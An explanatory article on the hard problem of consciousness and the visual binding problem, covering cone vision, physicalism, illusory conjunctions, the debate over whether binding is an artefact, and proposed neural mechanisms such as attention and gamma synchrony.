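# The hard problem of consciousness and the binding problem: can physics and neuroscience fully explain perception?

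## What would a complete physical account of seeing have to explain?

The binding problem and the hard problem of consciousness are two unsolved problems about how perception relates to the brain. The binding problem is how the brain combines the colour, shape and motion of a single object when partly different groups of nerve cells respond to each. The hard problem is why brain activity comes with any experience at all, and why it comes with the particular experience it does. Psychologists and neuroscientists have done most of the work on the binding problem and philosophers most of the work on the hard problem, though each group has also worked a good deal on the other's problem. Both problems bear on the older question of whether a complete physical description of the world would leave out anything about what happens when someone sees.

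A person with ordinary colour vision looks at a red circle beside a green square, on a grey background in daylight. She easily sees a red circle and a green square, rather than two shapes and two separate colours, and the red looks a certain way to her. Every problem discussed below can be posed as a question about this scene.

### Light and the three cones

Daylight is a mixture of wavelengths, and the eye responds to those between roughly 400 and 700 nanometres. A surface absorbs some of this light and reflects the rest. *The representation of colored objects in macaque color patches* explains that the world appears coloured because materials differ in their reflectance spectra, the share of light they reflect at each wavelength. The circle reflects mostly long wavelengths and the square mostly middle ones. Fully describing the light that reaches the eye from each shape would in principle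 take infinitely many numbers, one for the amount of light at each wavelength.

The eye reduces that list to three. Daytime colour vision starts in the retina with the L, M and S cones, three types of light-sensitive cell named for long, middle and short wavelengths. *Formulae for generating standard and individual human cone spectral sensitivities* (Stockman and Rider, 2023) puts the peak absorption of their pigments at 551.9, 529.8 and 416.9 nanometres. The popular names "red", "green" and "blue" cones are misleading, because the L and M peaks lie only 22 nanometres apart and light at the L peak looks yellowish green. The circle's red appearance depends on its exciting the L cones a good deal more than the M cones.

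A single cone carries almost no information about colour. Its output depends only on the rate at which it absorbs photons, a principle called univariance, so a dim light near its wavelength of peak sensitivity and a brighter light further from that wavelength can produce the same response. Colour information exists only in the pattern of responses across the three cone types. *The relativity of color perception* (2025) notes that the space of possible spectra has infinitely many dimensions while the space of perceived colours has three, so infinitely many different spectra produce the same cone outputs.

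Metamers are physically different lights that look the same. The classic example is the Rayleigh match, a standard test for colour deficiency in which the viewer compares two patches of light. On one common version of the instrument, one patch is amber light at 589 nanometres, and the other is a mixture of green light at 537 nanometres and red light at 666, with essentially no light at 589. The viewer adjusts the ratio of red to green, and the brightness of the amber, until the patches look identical.

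Some invented numbers show why a match is possible. Suppose the amber light produces 86 units of response in the L cones and 45 in the M cones. The green beam produces 36 and 40, and the red beam 50 and 5. Together the two beams produce 36 + 50 = 86 in the L cones and 40 + 5 = 45 in the M cones, the same as the amber light. (The S cones barely respond at these wavelengths, so they can be ignored.) The amber light and the mixture have practically no wavelength in common, but they have the same effect on the retina, and no later stage of the visual system can recover the difference from those signals.

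A colour match holds for a particular viewer. Ling, Bilgiç and colleagues (2025), in *Assessment of the Penn anomaloscope*, had 32 people, eight of them with anomalous colour vision, make Rayleigh matches on two separate days. The other 24 were normal by every test, but their matches still differed from person to person in a stable way, with a correlation of 0.89 between the first day's settings and the second's. Two people with normal colour vision can look at the circle and the square and get slightly different cone signals from the same surfaces.

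### From the retina to the cortex

Later cells in the retina set the output of one cone type against another, which is called opponent coding. Some of the ganglion cells, whose fibres form the optic nerve, fire more when L cones respond and less when M cones do, and others do the reverse. A second channel sets the S cones against L and M together. The circle and the square push the L-against-M channel in opposite directions. The signals then pass through the lateral geniculate nucleus, a relay deep in the brain. *Representation of Cone-Opponent Color Space in Macaque Early Visual Cortices* describes how the two colour channels run mainly through different layers of this nucleus, while a third set of layers carries brightness but no colour.

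The L-against-M channel corresponds only roughly to seeing red and green. According to *Pattern forming mechanisms of color vision*, the wavelengths people choose as pure hues do not match well with the wavelengths that isolate each channel, and researchers have no consensus on how or where the brain turns the channels' signals into hue. For example, *Cone opponent functional domains in primary visual cortex combine signals* (Li, Garg and colleagues, 2022) points out that a red that is neither purplish nor orangish does not occur in the rainbow. Producing it requires a mixture of long-wavelength light and some short-wavelength light. So if the circle looks pure red against its grey background, its surface is probably reflecting a little short-wavelength light too.

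The two colour channels arrive in different layers of V1, the primary visual cortex at the back of the brain. Li and colleagues imaged V1 in macaque monkeys and found small regions where the channels overlap. These overlaps match the combinations that earlier models, based on people's colour judgements, had predicted for red, green, yellow and blue. They conclude that colour appearance begins in V1 and probably needs further processing in later areas.

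V4 is one of those later areas. Zeki (2015), in *Area V5*, writes that cells in V1 and V2 respond to particular wavebands, whereas cells in V4 keep responding to a colour when the wavelengths change, as they do when someone switches on a lamp at dusk and the circle still looks red. V5, also called MT, is especially important for motion. Its cells respond to the direction in which something moves and, Zeki reports, do so regardless of its colour and often of its form. If the circle started to roll, they would respond just as well if it were green. The areas differ in emphasis, but researchers dispute how strictly their functions are separated. Zeki defends specialised areas, whereas Taylor and Xu (2022), in *Representation of color, form, and their conjunction*, could read both colour and form from activity in V1 to V4 and in several higher regions.

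### Capacities and experiences

Most of this physiology offers functional explanations, which explain a capacity by identifying the mechanism that performs it. This kind of explanation works well across the sciences. The philosopher David Chalmers uses genetics as his model in *How can we construct a science of consciousness?* (2004). Biologists wanted to know how organisms pass on their characteristics, and they found that it happens through the copying of DNA.

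The Rayleigh match is a small, nearly complete example of the same kind of explanation. The capacity to be explained is accepting some red-green mixtures as a match for amber and rejecting others. Ling and colleagues measured the spectrum of each light, multiplied it by published cone sensitivities, and calculated the mixture that would produce the same ratio of L to M response as the amber. The calculated settings were close to the ones people chose. (The test is cleaner for normal viewers, since the published sensitivities for anomalous viewers came partly from fitting earlier Rayleigh matches.) This is a good explanation of why people accept the two lights as a match. No explanation of V4 is as complete, but it is fairly clear what a complete one would look like.

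There is also something it is like for the viewer to see the circle, and it differs from what it is like to see the square. Phenomenal consciousness, or experience, is this aspect of a mental state: what it is like to be in it. "Conscious" has other meanings, such as being awake or being able to report what is in front of one, but those are capacities, and functional explanation suits them.

Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as the way red looks. In *Qualia*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Michael Tye distinguishes four uses of the word. In the broadest, qualia are the qualities people notice when they attend to what an experience is like, and Tye thinks it is hard to deny that these exist. In the narrowest, which he finds in Daniel Dennett among others, qualia are intrinsic, non-physical and impossible to put into words, and the person who has them cannot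 be mistaken about them. A philosopher who denies that qualia exist may mean only the narrow kind, and may still agree that red looks some way. This section needs only the broad sense.

### How one set of facts can fix another

Physicalism is the view that everything, including minds, is physical or fixed by the physical. Physicalists accept that debts, poems and headaches exist, but hold that the physical facts fix them all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Physicalism* (2001) introduces the idea with the philosopher David Lewis's example of a picture made of dots. A computer screen works just as well as an example.

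Suppose a screen shows the circle and the square in an image 200 pixels wide and 100 high. Each pixel has three numbers, for the brightness of its red, green and blue elements, which makes 60,000 numbers in total. None of them is an entry for "circle", yet together they determine that the image contains a circle and that the circle is to the left of a square. Two images can't differ in whether they contain a circle without differing in at least one pixel, so philosophers say that the shapes *supervene* on the pixels. The dependence runs in only one direction. If the circle moves slightly to the left, many of the numbers change, but the image still contains a circle.

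Physicalism holds that the physical facts determine all other facts, as the pixels in an image determine its shapes. If so, a world physically identical to ours would have the same mountains, the same court rulings and the same viewer, and red would look the same to her.

The pixel values do not settle whether the image *looks* red, since that depends on the viewer and the state of their eyes and brain. The physical facts that are supposed to fix the look of red therefore have to include facts about the viewer. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Supervenience* states that if physicalism is true, two people can differ in whether they have a given visual experience only if the electrochemical activity of their brains also differs. Some physicalists would also allow a difference in the two people's surroundings to count.

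Supervenience, the claim that experience never varies without a physical difference, is probably too weak to define physicalism. A dualist, someone who thinks experiences are a different kind of thing from anything physical, could accept supervenience by holding that experiences are necessarily tied to brain states. Many philosophers therefore ask for more, for example that experiences exist *in virtue of* physical facts, although they have not agreed on what that adds. Most do accept that physicalism requires at least supervenience. If two worlds could match in every particle but differ in how red looks, physicalism would be false.

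One major reason to believe physicalism, set out in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science entry on the subject, concerns causes. Someone asks the viewer to point at the red thing, and she points at the circle. Her arm moves because muscles contract, the muscles contract because nerves fire, and no step seems to need a cause from outside physics. If her seeing red is also one of the causes of her pointing, then it seems that seeing red must be physical too. A dualist can reply that the physical causes are incomplete, that the experience causes nothing, or that the pointing has two sufficient causes at once, but each of these replies is hard to accept.

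### Two questions about the scene

A complete physical account of seeing would have to explain how the brain matches each colour to the right shape. When a viewer looks at a red circle beside a green square, some of her brain cells respond to red, some to green, some to curved outlines and some to corners. If the colours were swapped, the list of features present would be the same, but she would see the difference immediately. Something in her brain must therefore differ between the two cases in a way that keeps each colour with its shape. Researchers call the correct assignment of features to objects feature binding. They have rival proposals for how it works and no settled answer, but they are all looking for a mechanism.

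Even if physiology explained every step from the cones to the viewer moving her arm and saying "red", including binding, one could apparently still ask why these processes come with any experience, and why with the experience of red rather than the one she has of the square. Philosophers disagree about whether that question asks for a mechanism. Chalmers argues that it does not, because a mechanism explains only what a system does. Others reply that there is nothing to explain beyond what the system does, and others expect a future neuroscience to answer the question in ways nobody can yet imagine. Cleeremans, Mudrik and Seth (2025), in *Consciousness science*, want a theory that accounts for both the functional and the felt properties of consciousness. They cite a review that counted more than 200 approaches to explaining consciousness, which differ widely in their metaphysical assumptions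 and in what counts as an explanation.

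## Why is it a problem to see which colour belongs to which shape?

Anyone who looks at a person sitting in a blue car sees at once that the car is blue and the person's nose is not. Reynolds and Desimone (1999) use this example to introduce the binding problem in *The Role of Neural Mechanisms of Attention in Solving the Binding Problem*. They point out that some cells in areas V2 and V4 respond to an object's orientation whatever its colour, while others respond to its colour whatever its shape. This separation causes no difficulty when the car is the only object in view, because every feature present must belong to it, but it does when there is a second object.

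### Four detectors and two scenes

A hypothetical visual system has just four detectors, one each for red, green, circles and squares. Each is active whenever its feature is in view, regardless of where the feature is.

| Scene | Red | Green | Circle | Square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red circle, green square | on | on | on | on |
| Green circle, red square | on | on | on | on |
| Red circle alone | on | off | on | off |

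The top two rows are the same. Any later stage that receives only these four signals gets the same input from both scenes, so it cannot tell them apart. The Rayleigh match involves the same kind of loss of information. *From Simple Receptors to Complex Multimodal Percepts* traces illustrations of this kind to Frank Rosenblatt, a pioneer of artificial neural networks. Since people can tell the scenes apart, the brain must have something that the four detectors lack.

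The ambiguity grows quickly with the number of objects. If every object in a scene has a different colour and a different shape, two objects allow two pairings, three allow six, and six allow 720, all with the same detectors active. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls the list of features present in a scene its feature code and the list of objects present its object code. The object code determines the feature code, since a scene containing a red circle must contain red, but the reverse is not true. The paper defines a representation's binding information beyond the features as the information it adds about the objects when the feature code is already known. For the circle and the square, that is at most one bit, the answer to a single yes-or-no question. For six objects with 720 equally likely pairings, it is about 9.5 bits.

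Keeping track of place could solve this problem. If each detector covered only a small patch of the scene, "red on the left" and "circle on the left" would be active together, and the pairing would be clear. Cells early in the visual pathway work roughly like this. Each has a receptive field, the region of the scene in which a stimulus can affect it, and in V1 these fields are small. But they get steadily larger along the pathway that serves object recognition. Reynolds and Desimone give typical V4 fields as several degrees wide near the centre of gaze (a thumb at arm's length covers about two), and in the inferior temporal cortex, further along, a single field can cover all of central vision. Large fields are presumably necessary for recognising big objects, and for recognising the same object wherever it appears. They also let the circle and the square fall within one cell's field, which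 creates the same ambiguity as with the four detectors. Reynolds and Desimone conclude that large receptive fields make the binding problem unavoidable.

Another remedy is to have detectors for combinations, such as a cell that responds only to red circles. Roelfsema (2023), in *Solving the binding problem*, notes that many cells in visual cortex respond to combinations, such as red vertical lines. But there are too many possible combinations for this to work in general. Telling apart 20 colours, 50 shapes and 8 directions of motion takes 78 separate detectors, or 8,000 if every combination needs its own. Adding ten textures raises the figures to 88 and 80,000. Roelfsema argues that the possible combinations outnumber the neurons in the visual brain, and people can also see which parts belong together in shapes that are completely new to them.

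### When binding goes wrong

If the brain registers features separately and then has to combine them, it should sometimes combine them wrongly. Errors in which someone sees real features in the wrong combination are called illusory conjunctions. Anne Treisman and Hilary Schmidt reported them in 1982, in *Illusory Conjunctions in the Perception of Objects*. As Roelfsema describes the experiment, they briefly showed people two digits with a few coloured letters between them. The main task was to report the digits, and participants then reported the letters and their colours. Sometimes they gave one letter the colour of another. For example, a person who was shown a blue T and a brown R might report a brown T.

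Guessing would produce some of these errors, so Treisman and Schmidt compared swaps with reports of colours that were not in the display, and found that swaps were more common. They also found swaps in matching tasks that put little load on memory, which makes it less likely that people saw the letters correctly and then misremembered them. According to Reynolds and Desimone, people who know which letter to attend to typically see it correctly, while people who have to divide their attention often mix up letters and colours. Treisman explains this with feature integration theory, which holds that attention joins features such as colour and shape.

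Even full attention may not always join features. In *Non-binding relationship between visual features*, Rangelov and Zeki (2014) briefly showed people single bars and asked for the colour or the orientation. If the brain held each bar as one item, accuracy on the two features should rise and fall together. They found that it did not, and concluded that binding does not necessarily happen even when someone attends to a single object. This is weaker evidence than a swap of features between objects, since there was no other bar on the screen to which people could wrongly assign the colour.

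People make these errors in laboratory experiments. In *The eye that binds*, Reuther, Chakravarthi and Hunt (2019) recall Treisman and Schmidt's remark that people don't notice such mistakes in everyday life, although they attend to only a small part of what is in front of them. One possible reason is that people know what colour things usually are, so someone glancing at a lawn doesn't need to work out which object the green belongs to.

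A patient known as R.M. made the same errors even with plenty of time to look. Two strokes had damaged both his parietal lobes, which lie towards the top and back of the brain, and neighbouring occipital areas. Stacia Friedman-Hill, Lynn Robertson and Treisman, who published the case in 1995, showed him two coloured letters at a time. According to Reynolds and Desimone, he often gave one letter the other's colour even after viewing them for up to ten seconds. UC Davis' *Patient Reveals Clues to How Brain 'Binds' Images Together* describes him as able to read small letters and name any single colour, but unable to see two letters in their proper colours. *Illusory Conjunctions of Color and Motion With Shape Following Bilateral Parietal Lesions* reports that he also often matched the shape of one letter with the motion of the other.

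*A world unglued* reports that R.M. also had great trouble saying where an item was on a screen, whether in absolute terms or relative to other items. This would be expected if the brain uses location to work out which features go together. But his lesions were large and he had severe problems with attention generally, so his case alone can't separate the effects of losing spatial information from those of losing attention. A patient with damage to one parietal lobe gives a cleaner comparison because she served as her own control. *Attention and Feature Integration* reports that she made far more illusory conjunctions on the side opposite her lesion while a digit task held her attention in the middle of the display. Without the digit task, errors on that side fell sharply.

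Brain imaging in people without such damage also points to the parietal lobes. *Reimagining the binding problem(s) for the 21st century* (Taylor and Karakose-Akbiyik, 2026) presents the abstracts of a symposium that included work by Ana Chica and colleagues at the University of Granada. Chica's group compared trials in which people combined features correctly with trials in which they combined them incorrectly. Correct trials showed more activity across a range of brain regions and stronger coupling between occipital, parietal and frontal areas. Incorrect trials showed a stronger early response in V1 and V2.

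### Colour and motion out of step

To bind features correctly, the brain also has to match their timing. Konstantinos Moutoussis and Semir Zeki reported in 1997 that people pair a colour with motion that occurred slightly earlier, as if they perceived colour roughly 70 to 80 milliseconds before motion.

For example, suppose a pattern alternates between turning clockwise for 250 milliseconds and anticlockwise for 250. It changes from red to green halfway through each clockwise turn and back to red halfway through each anticlockwise turn, so each clockwise turn is red for 125 milliseconds and then green for 125. If a viewer perceives motion 80 milliseconds late relative to colour, the clockwise turn she sees overlaps with the last 45 milliseconds of the red and the first 205 of the green, so the pattern seems mostly green while it turns clockwise. Arnold (2026), in *Suggestions that there is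 no visual binding problem ignore evidence*, describes a rotating display with this half-and-half timing, and people do report it as mostly green when it turns clockwise.

Researchers disagree about the cause. Recordings cast some doubt on a simple delay in processing motion, because cells in motion areas respond sooner, on average, than cells in colour areas such as V4. Another proposal is that the brain processes colour and motion at the same speed but matches the wrong moments of the two sequences. Arnold argues that on any of these accounts the brain has to pair colours with motions, and here it pairs them wrongly.

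People can also combine colour and motion wrongly in a steady display that they can view for as long as they like. Wu, Kanai and Shimojo (2004), in *Steady-state misbinding of colour and motion*, used a screen filled with red and green dots. In the centre, for example, the red dots drift up and the green dots drift down, while towards the edges the directions are reversed. People who keep their eyes on the centre tend to see the same pairing at the edges, so that all the red dots seem to drift up. They correctly see both colours and both directions at the edges, but match them wrongly.

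Part of the effect may come from the choice of colours. Gunther and McKinney (2020), in *Poor peripheral binding depends in part on stimulus color*, note that Wu and colleagues used red and green, as did a similar experiment with coloured lines. People are relatively bad at telling red from green away from the centre of gaze, so some of what looks like poor binding could be poor colour vision.

### The case that the problem is an artefact

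Scholte and de Haan (2025), in *Beyond binding*, argue that neuroscientists may have created the binding problem themselves by assuming that the brain handles colour, shape and motion separately and so must put them back together. On their view, visual areas respond to patterns of features that tend to occur together in nature, so there is no separate colour signal that has to be matched to a shape.

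Scholte and de Haan cite physiological evidence that cells and brain areas respond to several features at once. Early researchers looked for motion responses in V5 and colour responses in V4, found them, and rarely tested for anything else. When experimenters varied the orientation, length, speed and direction of stimuli together in ferrets, different combinations activated the same groups of cells. Scholte and de Haan also re-examined the famous patient cases. L.M., the standard case of motion blindness, could see slow movement and also had trouble with some shapes. M.S., a standard case of colour blindness from brain damage, was also bad at recognising objects and faces.

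The largest body of evidence comes from stroke patients. In *Visual feature processing in a large stroke cohort*, Lugtmeijer, Sobolewska, Scholte, de Haan and colleagues (2025) tested 307 people on eight features, including colour, shape, motion and texture, and compared the results with maps of the damage. If V4 were the colour area, people with damage there should have had particular trouble with colour. The team found no reliable link between damage to a specific area in the back of the brain and trouble with a particular feature. The method did detect the well-known link between damage to V1, V2 and V3 and blind regions in the visual field, so it was not simply insensitive. The deficits are not rare either. An earlier study, *Mid-range visual deficits after stroke*, found impairments in about 13% of patients for shape and 26% for motion, counting patients as impaired if they scored within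 the range of the worst 5% of healthy people. Still, a stroke damages whatever the blocked artery supplied, which seldom coincides with one visual area, so the absence of a link is only moderate evidence against specialised areas.

Scholte and de Haan's other example is deep neural networks, which have many layers and learn from images. These networks recognise objects without sorting features into separate streams and then rejoining them. Scholte and de Haan suggest that the explosion of combinations does not occur because natural images contain only a small share of the combinations that are logically possible. They accept that such networks have trouble keeping track of an object while it is temporarily hidden.

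They interpret illusory conjunctions the same way. Vision normally relies on regularities such as the typical colours and textures of leaves and fruits. A flashed array of letters in arbitrary colours removes these regularities, since a T can be any colour. On this view, colour swaps between letters show what happens without such regularities and reveal little about ordinary seeing.

### Does mixing features solve the problem?

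A cell that responds to both colour and shape may not show which colour belongs to which shape. Suppose a cell responds to an object with 3 units for red or 1 for green, plus 2 for a circle or 1 for a square, and its responses to two objects add together. A scene with a red circle and a green square produces 5 + 2 = 7 units, and a scene with a green circle and a red square produces 3 + 4 = 7. Reynolds and Desimone found that cells in V2 and V4 respond to two stimuli with something closer to a weighted average than a sum, but if the weights are equal, both scenes still produce the same response, 3.5 units. In either case, the cell can distinguish the scenes only if it responds to some combination of colour and shape by more or less than the separate features predict, for example with an extra 4 units for a red circle.

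The relevant evidence is therefore about combinations of features, and it is less favourable to Scholte and de Haan. Taylor and Xu, who had found colour and form together in the same visual areas, reported in the 2026 symposium that activity along the object-recognition pathway generally did not show which colour went with which form. In contrast, artificial networks trained on object recognition increasingly coded colour and form as combinations in their later layers. Brain imaging averages over very large numbers of cells, so it could miss scattered cells that respond to combinations. But the finding suggests that features can share tissue and remain unbound.

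Artificial networks have also made binding errors. Roelfsema (2023) asked DALL-E 2, an image generator that OpenAI released in 2022, for a blue zebra, a green tree and a red giraffe, and got a blue giraffe and a red zebra. Campbell and colleagues (2025), cited by Huang and colleagues, found that a model that describes images became steadily less accurate as more of the objects in a scene shared features. Huang's team studied DINOv2, a 2023 network that divides an image into patches and computes a list of numbers for each patch, plus one summary list for the whole image. They showed it images of 18 coloured shapes and trained a decoder to recover which of 64 possible objects were there. The decoder recovered 48.5% of the binding information from the summary and 92.2% from the patches. When they restricted the decoder to weighted sums of the summary's numbers, it recovered under 1% of the binding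 information beyond the features, against 38% when it could also multiply pairs of numbers. This is much as the example of the additive cell suggests. Newer models may not share these failures. The more lasting result is that DINOv2 kept most of the pairings where it kept places apart and lost about half of them where it pooled the whole image, which is Reynolds and Desimone's point about large receptive fields.

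### The replies

Arnold objects to the evidence that Scholte and de Haan use, and especially to what they leave out. He thinks artificial networks are probably irrelevant, because they work under different constraints and fail at some tasks that people find easy. He accepts that many visual cells respond to several features, and that the problem may differ slightly from the one researchers first had in mind. His main objection is that people systematically bind colours to the wrong motions, which a theory without binding cannot explain. In one example, a red windmill with a thin green arc on each arm spins rapidly. Viewers see a stationary green ring, which sometimes disappears, leaving arms that look red all over. Arnold argues that parts of the visual system must be producing different results and competing with each other.

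Such displays show that binding errors don't require a very brief glimpse. But the objection that the stimuli are artificial still applies, since red and green dots drifting through each other are at least as unnatural as coloured letters.

Arnold also disputes the reading of the stroke study. He points out that Lugtmeijer and colleagues linked selective motion deficits to damage in two places, the right temporo-parietal junction and the right lateral occipital cortex. This finding counts against any claim that feature deficits never go with damage to a particular region. It gives less support to the traditional picture, which assigns motion to V5, because Scholte and de Haan's narrower claim is that motion deficits did not follow damage to V5.

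In *Feature binding in biological and artificial vision* (2025), Pieter Roelfsema and Thomas Serre defend the premise that Scholte and de Haan reject. According to Scholte and de Haan's second article, *Beyond binding* (2026), Roelfsema and Serre argue that the brain does hold features in separate maps, and that seeing coherent objects generally requires binding across them. Scholte and de Haan reply that brain areas have specialities without being separate. V5 responds very strongly to motion but also to depth and three-dimensional structure, and a patch of V4 that favours colour still carries information about form. From this they argue that most combinations that occur in nature are available from the first sweep of activity through the visual system.

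They also concede that the brain needs attention and feedback between areas to bind features when natural regularities fail, because of clutter, camouflage or one object partly hiding another. They say the same of tasks in which people must explicitly judge a relation. For example, people recognise a hand almost automatically, but they may need attention and feedback to see whose hand it is. The remaining dispute is about how often the brain needs these processes.

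Regularities in nature don't help a viewer pair the colours and shapes of the red circle and the green square, because circles are no more likely than squares to be red. Yet a viewer who looks for a second or so pairs them correctly, and she would do so even with colours and shapes she had never seen together. Her success is harder to dismiss as a laboratory artefact than the errors are, because people also pair colours and shapes correctly whenever they see a stranger's coat or a newly painted door. Overlapping codes might explain this success if enough cells respond to combinations within small enough regions. But that would explain how the brain solves the binding problem, so it wouldn't show that the brain never had one.

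## How might the brain join colour to shape?

Separate detectors for colour and shape would respond the same way to a red circle beside a green square as to a green circle beside a red square. Researchers have proposed five main mechanisms the brain might use to distinguish such scenes: attention to one place at a time, cells that respond to combinations, synchronised firing, raised firing rates, and feedback from later visual areas to earlier ones. Some of these are compatible, and some may describe the same process at different levels.

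### Attention to one place at a time

According to feature integration theory, the brain registers features such as colour and orientation automatically and across the whole scene at once. Attention then selects one location and combines the features there into a single object. When the viewer attends to the circle, the only colour at that location is red and the only shape is a circle, so they can combine in only one way. She then moves her attention to the square.

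This leads to a prediction about how long people take to find a target among other items. If the target has a feature that nothing else has, the number of other items should hardly matter. If only a combination of features distinguishes it, people have to check the items one by one, so each extra item should add a fixed amount of time. When the target is present, they will find it about halfway through on average, so each extra item should add about half as much time as when the target is absent.

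Treisman and Gelade (1980), in *A Feature-Integration Theory of Attention*, tested this with six people and cards showing 1, 5, 15 or 30 coloured letters. In one condition they looked for a green T among brown Ts and green Xs. In the other they looked for any blue letter or any S among the same brown Ts and green Xs.

| Target | Added time per letter, target present | Added time per letter, target absent |
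|---|---|---|
| Green T (a combination) | 28.7 ms | 67.1 ms |
| Blue letter or S (a single feature) | 3.1 ms | 25.1 ms |

The line fitted to these results gives a time of about 0.43 seconds to find a green T on its own and 1.26 seconds to find one on a card of 30 letters. For the green T, the ratio of the two times per letter was 0.43, fairly close to the predicted half. On cards with a single letter, people found the green T no more slowly than the blue letter or the S, which fits the idea that combinations cause difficulty only when there is more than one object.

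Difficulty alone doesn't explain why search times for the green T rose in a straight line. When Treisman and Gelade varied how easily people could tell the colours and shapes apart, the added time per letter ranged from 20.5 to 55.1 milliseconds, but search times still rose in a straight line, with roughly the expected ratio. People took longer overall to find a medium-sized ellipse among larger and smaller ones than to find the green T, yet those times did not rise in a straight line.

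Search times can also rise in a straight line if the brain processes all the items together but has a limited capacity to share among them, so a straight line doesn't prove that people check items one at a time. Recordings of brain activity help distinguish these possibilities. *Visual attention* (Woodman, 2026) reviews recordings in people and monkeys that track attention as it moves from one possible target to another. The theory's best-developed successor, Jeremy Wolfe's Guided Search 6.0 (2021), keeps both the early registration of features and the shifts of attention. It adds roles for memory and object recognition and lets features steer attention, so that someone looking for a red circle can skip most of the green items.

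Recordings from single cells suggest that attention turns a scene with two objects into something close to a scene with one, which poses no binding problem. Woodman describes a V4 cell that responds strongly to a red vertical bar and weakly to a green horizontal one. If the cell fires 40 times a second for the red bar alone and 10 times for the green bar alone, it fires about 25 times, the average, when both are in its receptive field. When the monkey attends to the red bar, the rate moves towards 40, and when it attends to the green bar, towards 10.

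The theory also has to explain why people still see shapes with colours at the edge of a scene, where they are not attending. Treisman and Gelade think the brain combines unattended features too, but from expectation or at random. Expectation is usually enough, because people rarely see a blue sun in a yellow sky. Another difficulty is that attention cannot select by location alone. In experiments Roelfsema cites, people attend to one of two objects that overlap in the same place.

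### Cells that respond to combinations

Giving every combination its own cell takes even more cells when location is included. A visual system that distinguishes 10 colours, 10 shapes, 10 directions of motion and 100 places needs 130 detectors if each feature and place has its own, but 100,000 cells if each combination does.

The brain would need fewer detectors, 3,000 in all, if each of the 100 places had its own 30 for colour, shape and motion. Any features detected at the same place would then belong together. Shadlen and Movshon (1999), in *Synchrony Unbound*, similarly argue that joining colour and orientation at one location involves no explosion of combinations, because the maps in visual cortex already tie features to places. They think it is much harder to join the parts of an object across space, for example when several arrows lie on top of one another. But they concede that nobody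 knows how the brain recognises combinations even at one location.

The best evidence that combination cells contribute to perception is how quickly people can pair colour with orientation. In some experiments, a coloured pattern alternates between two pairings, such as red stripes tilted left and green stripes tilted right. *Neural limits of temporal feature binding in human visual cortex* (Schönemann, Merkel and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which people could report such pairings at about 19 to 35 alternations per second, or about 29 to 53 milliseconds per pattern, when colour and orientation were in the same place. The usual explanation is that cells in early visual cortex respond to the combination, or that single cells carry colour and orientation in different aspects of the timing of their firing.

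Combination cells can also respond to familiar objects. A cell that responds to zebras has in effect already joined the head, legs and stripes. But Roelfsema notes that the cell responds to many different zebras, so its activity doesn't show which edges in a particular picture belong to the zebra. He concludes that the brain needs a flexible way of grouping features as well as the fixed grouping that combination cells provide.

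It is also unclear how easily adults can acquire new combination cells. Two of Treisman and Gelade's volunteers searched for the green T on 1,664 trials. They got somewhat faster at first, but each extra letter still added to their search time, and they showed no sign of having developed a detector for green Ts.

### Firing at the same moment

In 1981 Christoph von der Malsburg proposed that the brain marks features as belonging together by the timing of nerve impulses. On this view, a cell's firing rate indicates how well its preferred feature matches what is there, and its timing indicates which group it belongs to. For example, if someone sees a red circle and a green square, the cells for red and for circles might fire together at 0, 25 and 50 milliseconds, and the cells for green and for squares at 12, 37 and 62. If the two colours changed places, the cells for red would fire in time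 with those for squares, but every cell's firing rate would stay the same. The scheme needs no extra cells, and it could keep several objects separate at once.

In 1989, Charles Gray, Wolf Singer and colleagues reported evidence that the brain might join features by synchronising the cells that respond to them. They recorded from the primary visual cortex of anaesthetised cats, at sites about 7 millimetres apart. Activity at the two sites was most synchronised when one long bar crossed both receptive fields, less synchronised when two separate bars moved in the same direction, and least synchronised when they moved in opposite directions. The cells often fired in a rhythm of around 40 cycles per second, within the gamma range (roughly 30 to 80).

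Shadlen and Movshon point out that the original paper reported this comparison for only two pairs of sites. They also object that, although synchrony could indicate that two features belong together, the theory doesn't explain how the brain first works out that they do.

Their next objection is that impulses often coincide by chance. Take a cell with ten inputs, each firing at random ten times a second. When one input fires, the probability that at least three more impulses arrive in the next 5 milliseconds is about 1.4%, so four impulses that close together would rarely occur by chance. But a real cortical cell has thousands of inputs. If 1,000 of them fire ten times a second, about 50 impulses arrive in every 5 milliseconds, whatever is in view. It is hard to see how the cell could pick out the few that are synchronised because they respond to the same object. Cells that could detect synchrony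 between the inputs for red and for circles would in effect be red-circle cells, which the theory was meant to make unnecessary.

Most direct tests have produced evidence against synchrony. Roelfsema, who worked on some of the early studies that supported it, describes an experiment in which monkeys saw two curves and had to mentally trace one from a central point to its far end. If synchrony binds the parts of a curve, V1 cells responding to the same curve should fire together more than cells responding to different curves, but they didn't. Gamma synchrony was absent, the slower synchrony that occurred was very weak (correlations of about 0.01), and one monkey showed none. *Does neuronal synchrony underlie visual feature grouping* (2005) reports largely negative results from tests in the motion area MT with objects that partly hid one another.

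Roelfsema also cites evidence that timing on this scale makes little difference to later stages. Mark Histed and John Maunsell used light to activate cells in the visual cortex of mice. A strong 3-millisecond pulse made the cells fire nearly together, while a weak 100-millisecond pulse produced the same number of impulses spread over a longer time. The mice detected both equally well. The experiment tested detection of artificial activation rather than binding in ordinary vision, but the theory depends on synchronised impulses having some special effect, and they showed none here.

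Parts of a display that change at the same moment tend to look like one group. This was used as evidence for synchrony because it might suggest that timing binds the parts, but Farid and Adelson (2001) showed with a new moving display that ordinary early visual processing could account for such results.

Besosa, Qin and colleagues (2026) raise further doubts about the gamma rhythm in *Spectral dependence as a framework for neural coordination*. They note that it varies strongly with the contrast and size of what is in view, and that it seems weaker and less consistent in people than in cats and some monkeys. They regard it as a consequence of how local circuits are built rather than a separate channel for information.

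Karimian, Roberts and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of gamma synchrony predict figure–ground perception in texture stimuli*, argue that synchrony is useful because it depends on the stimulus. Two metronomes on a shared plank fall into step if their speeds are similar enough and the plank links them strongly enough. In V1, higher contrast produces a faster rhythm, and cells that are closer together are more strongly linked. Neighbouring cells that respond to similar contrasts should therefore synchronise, while cells that are far apart or respond to very different contrasts should not.

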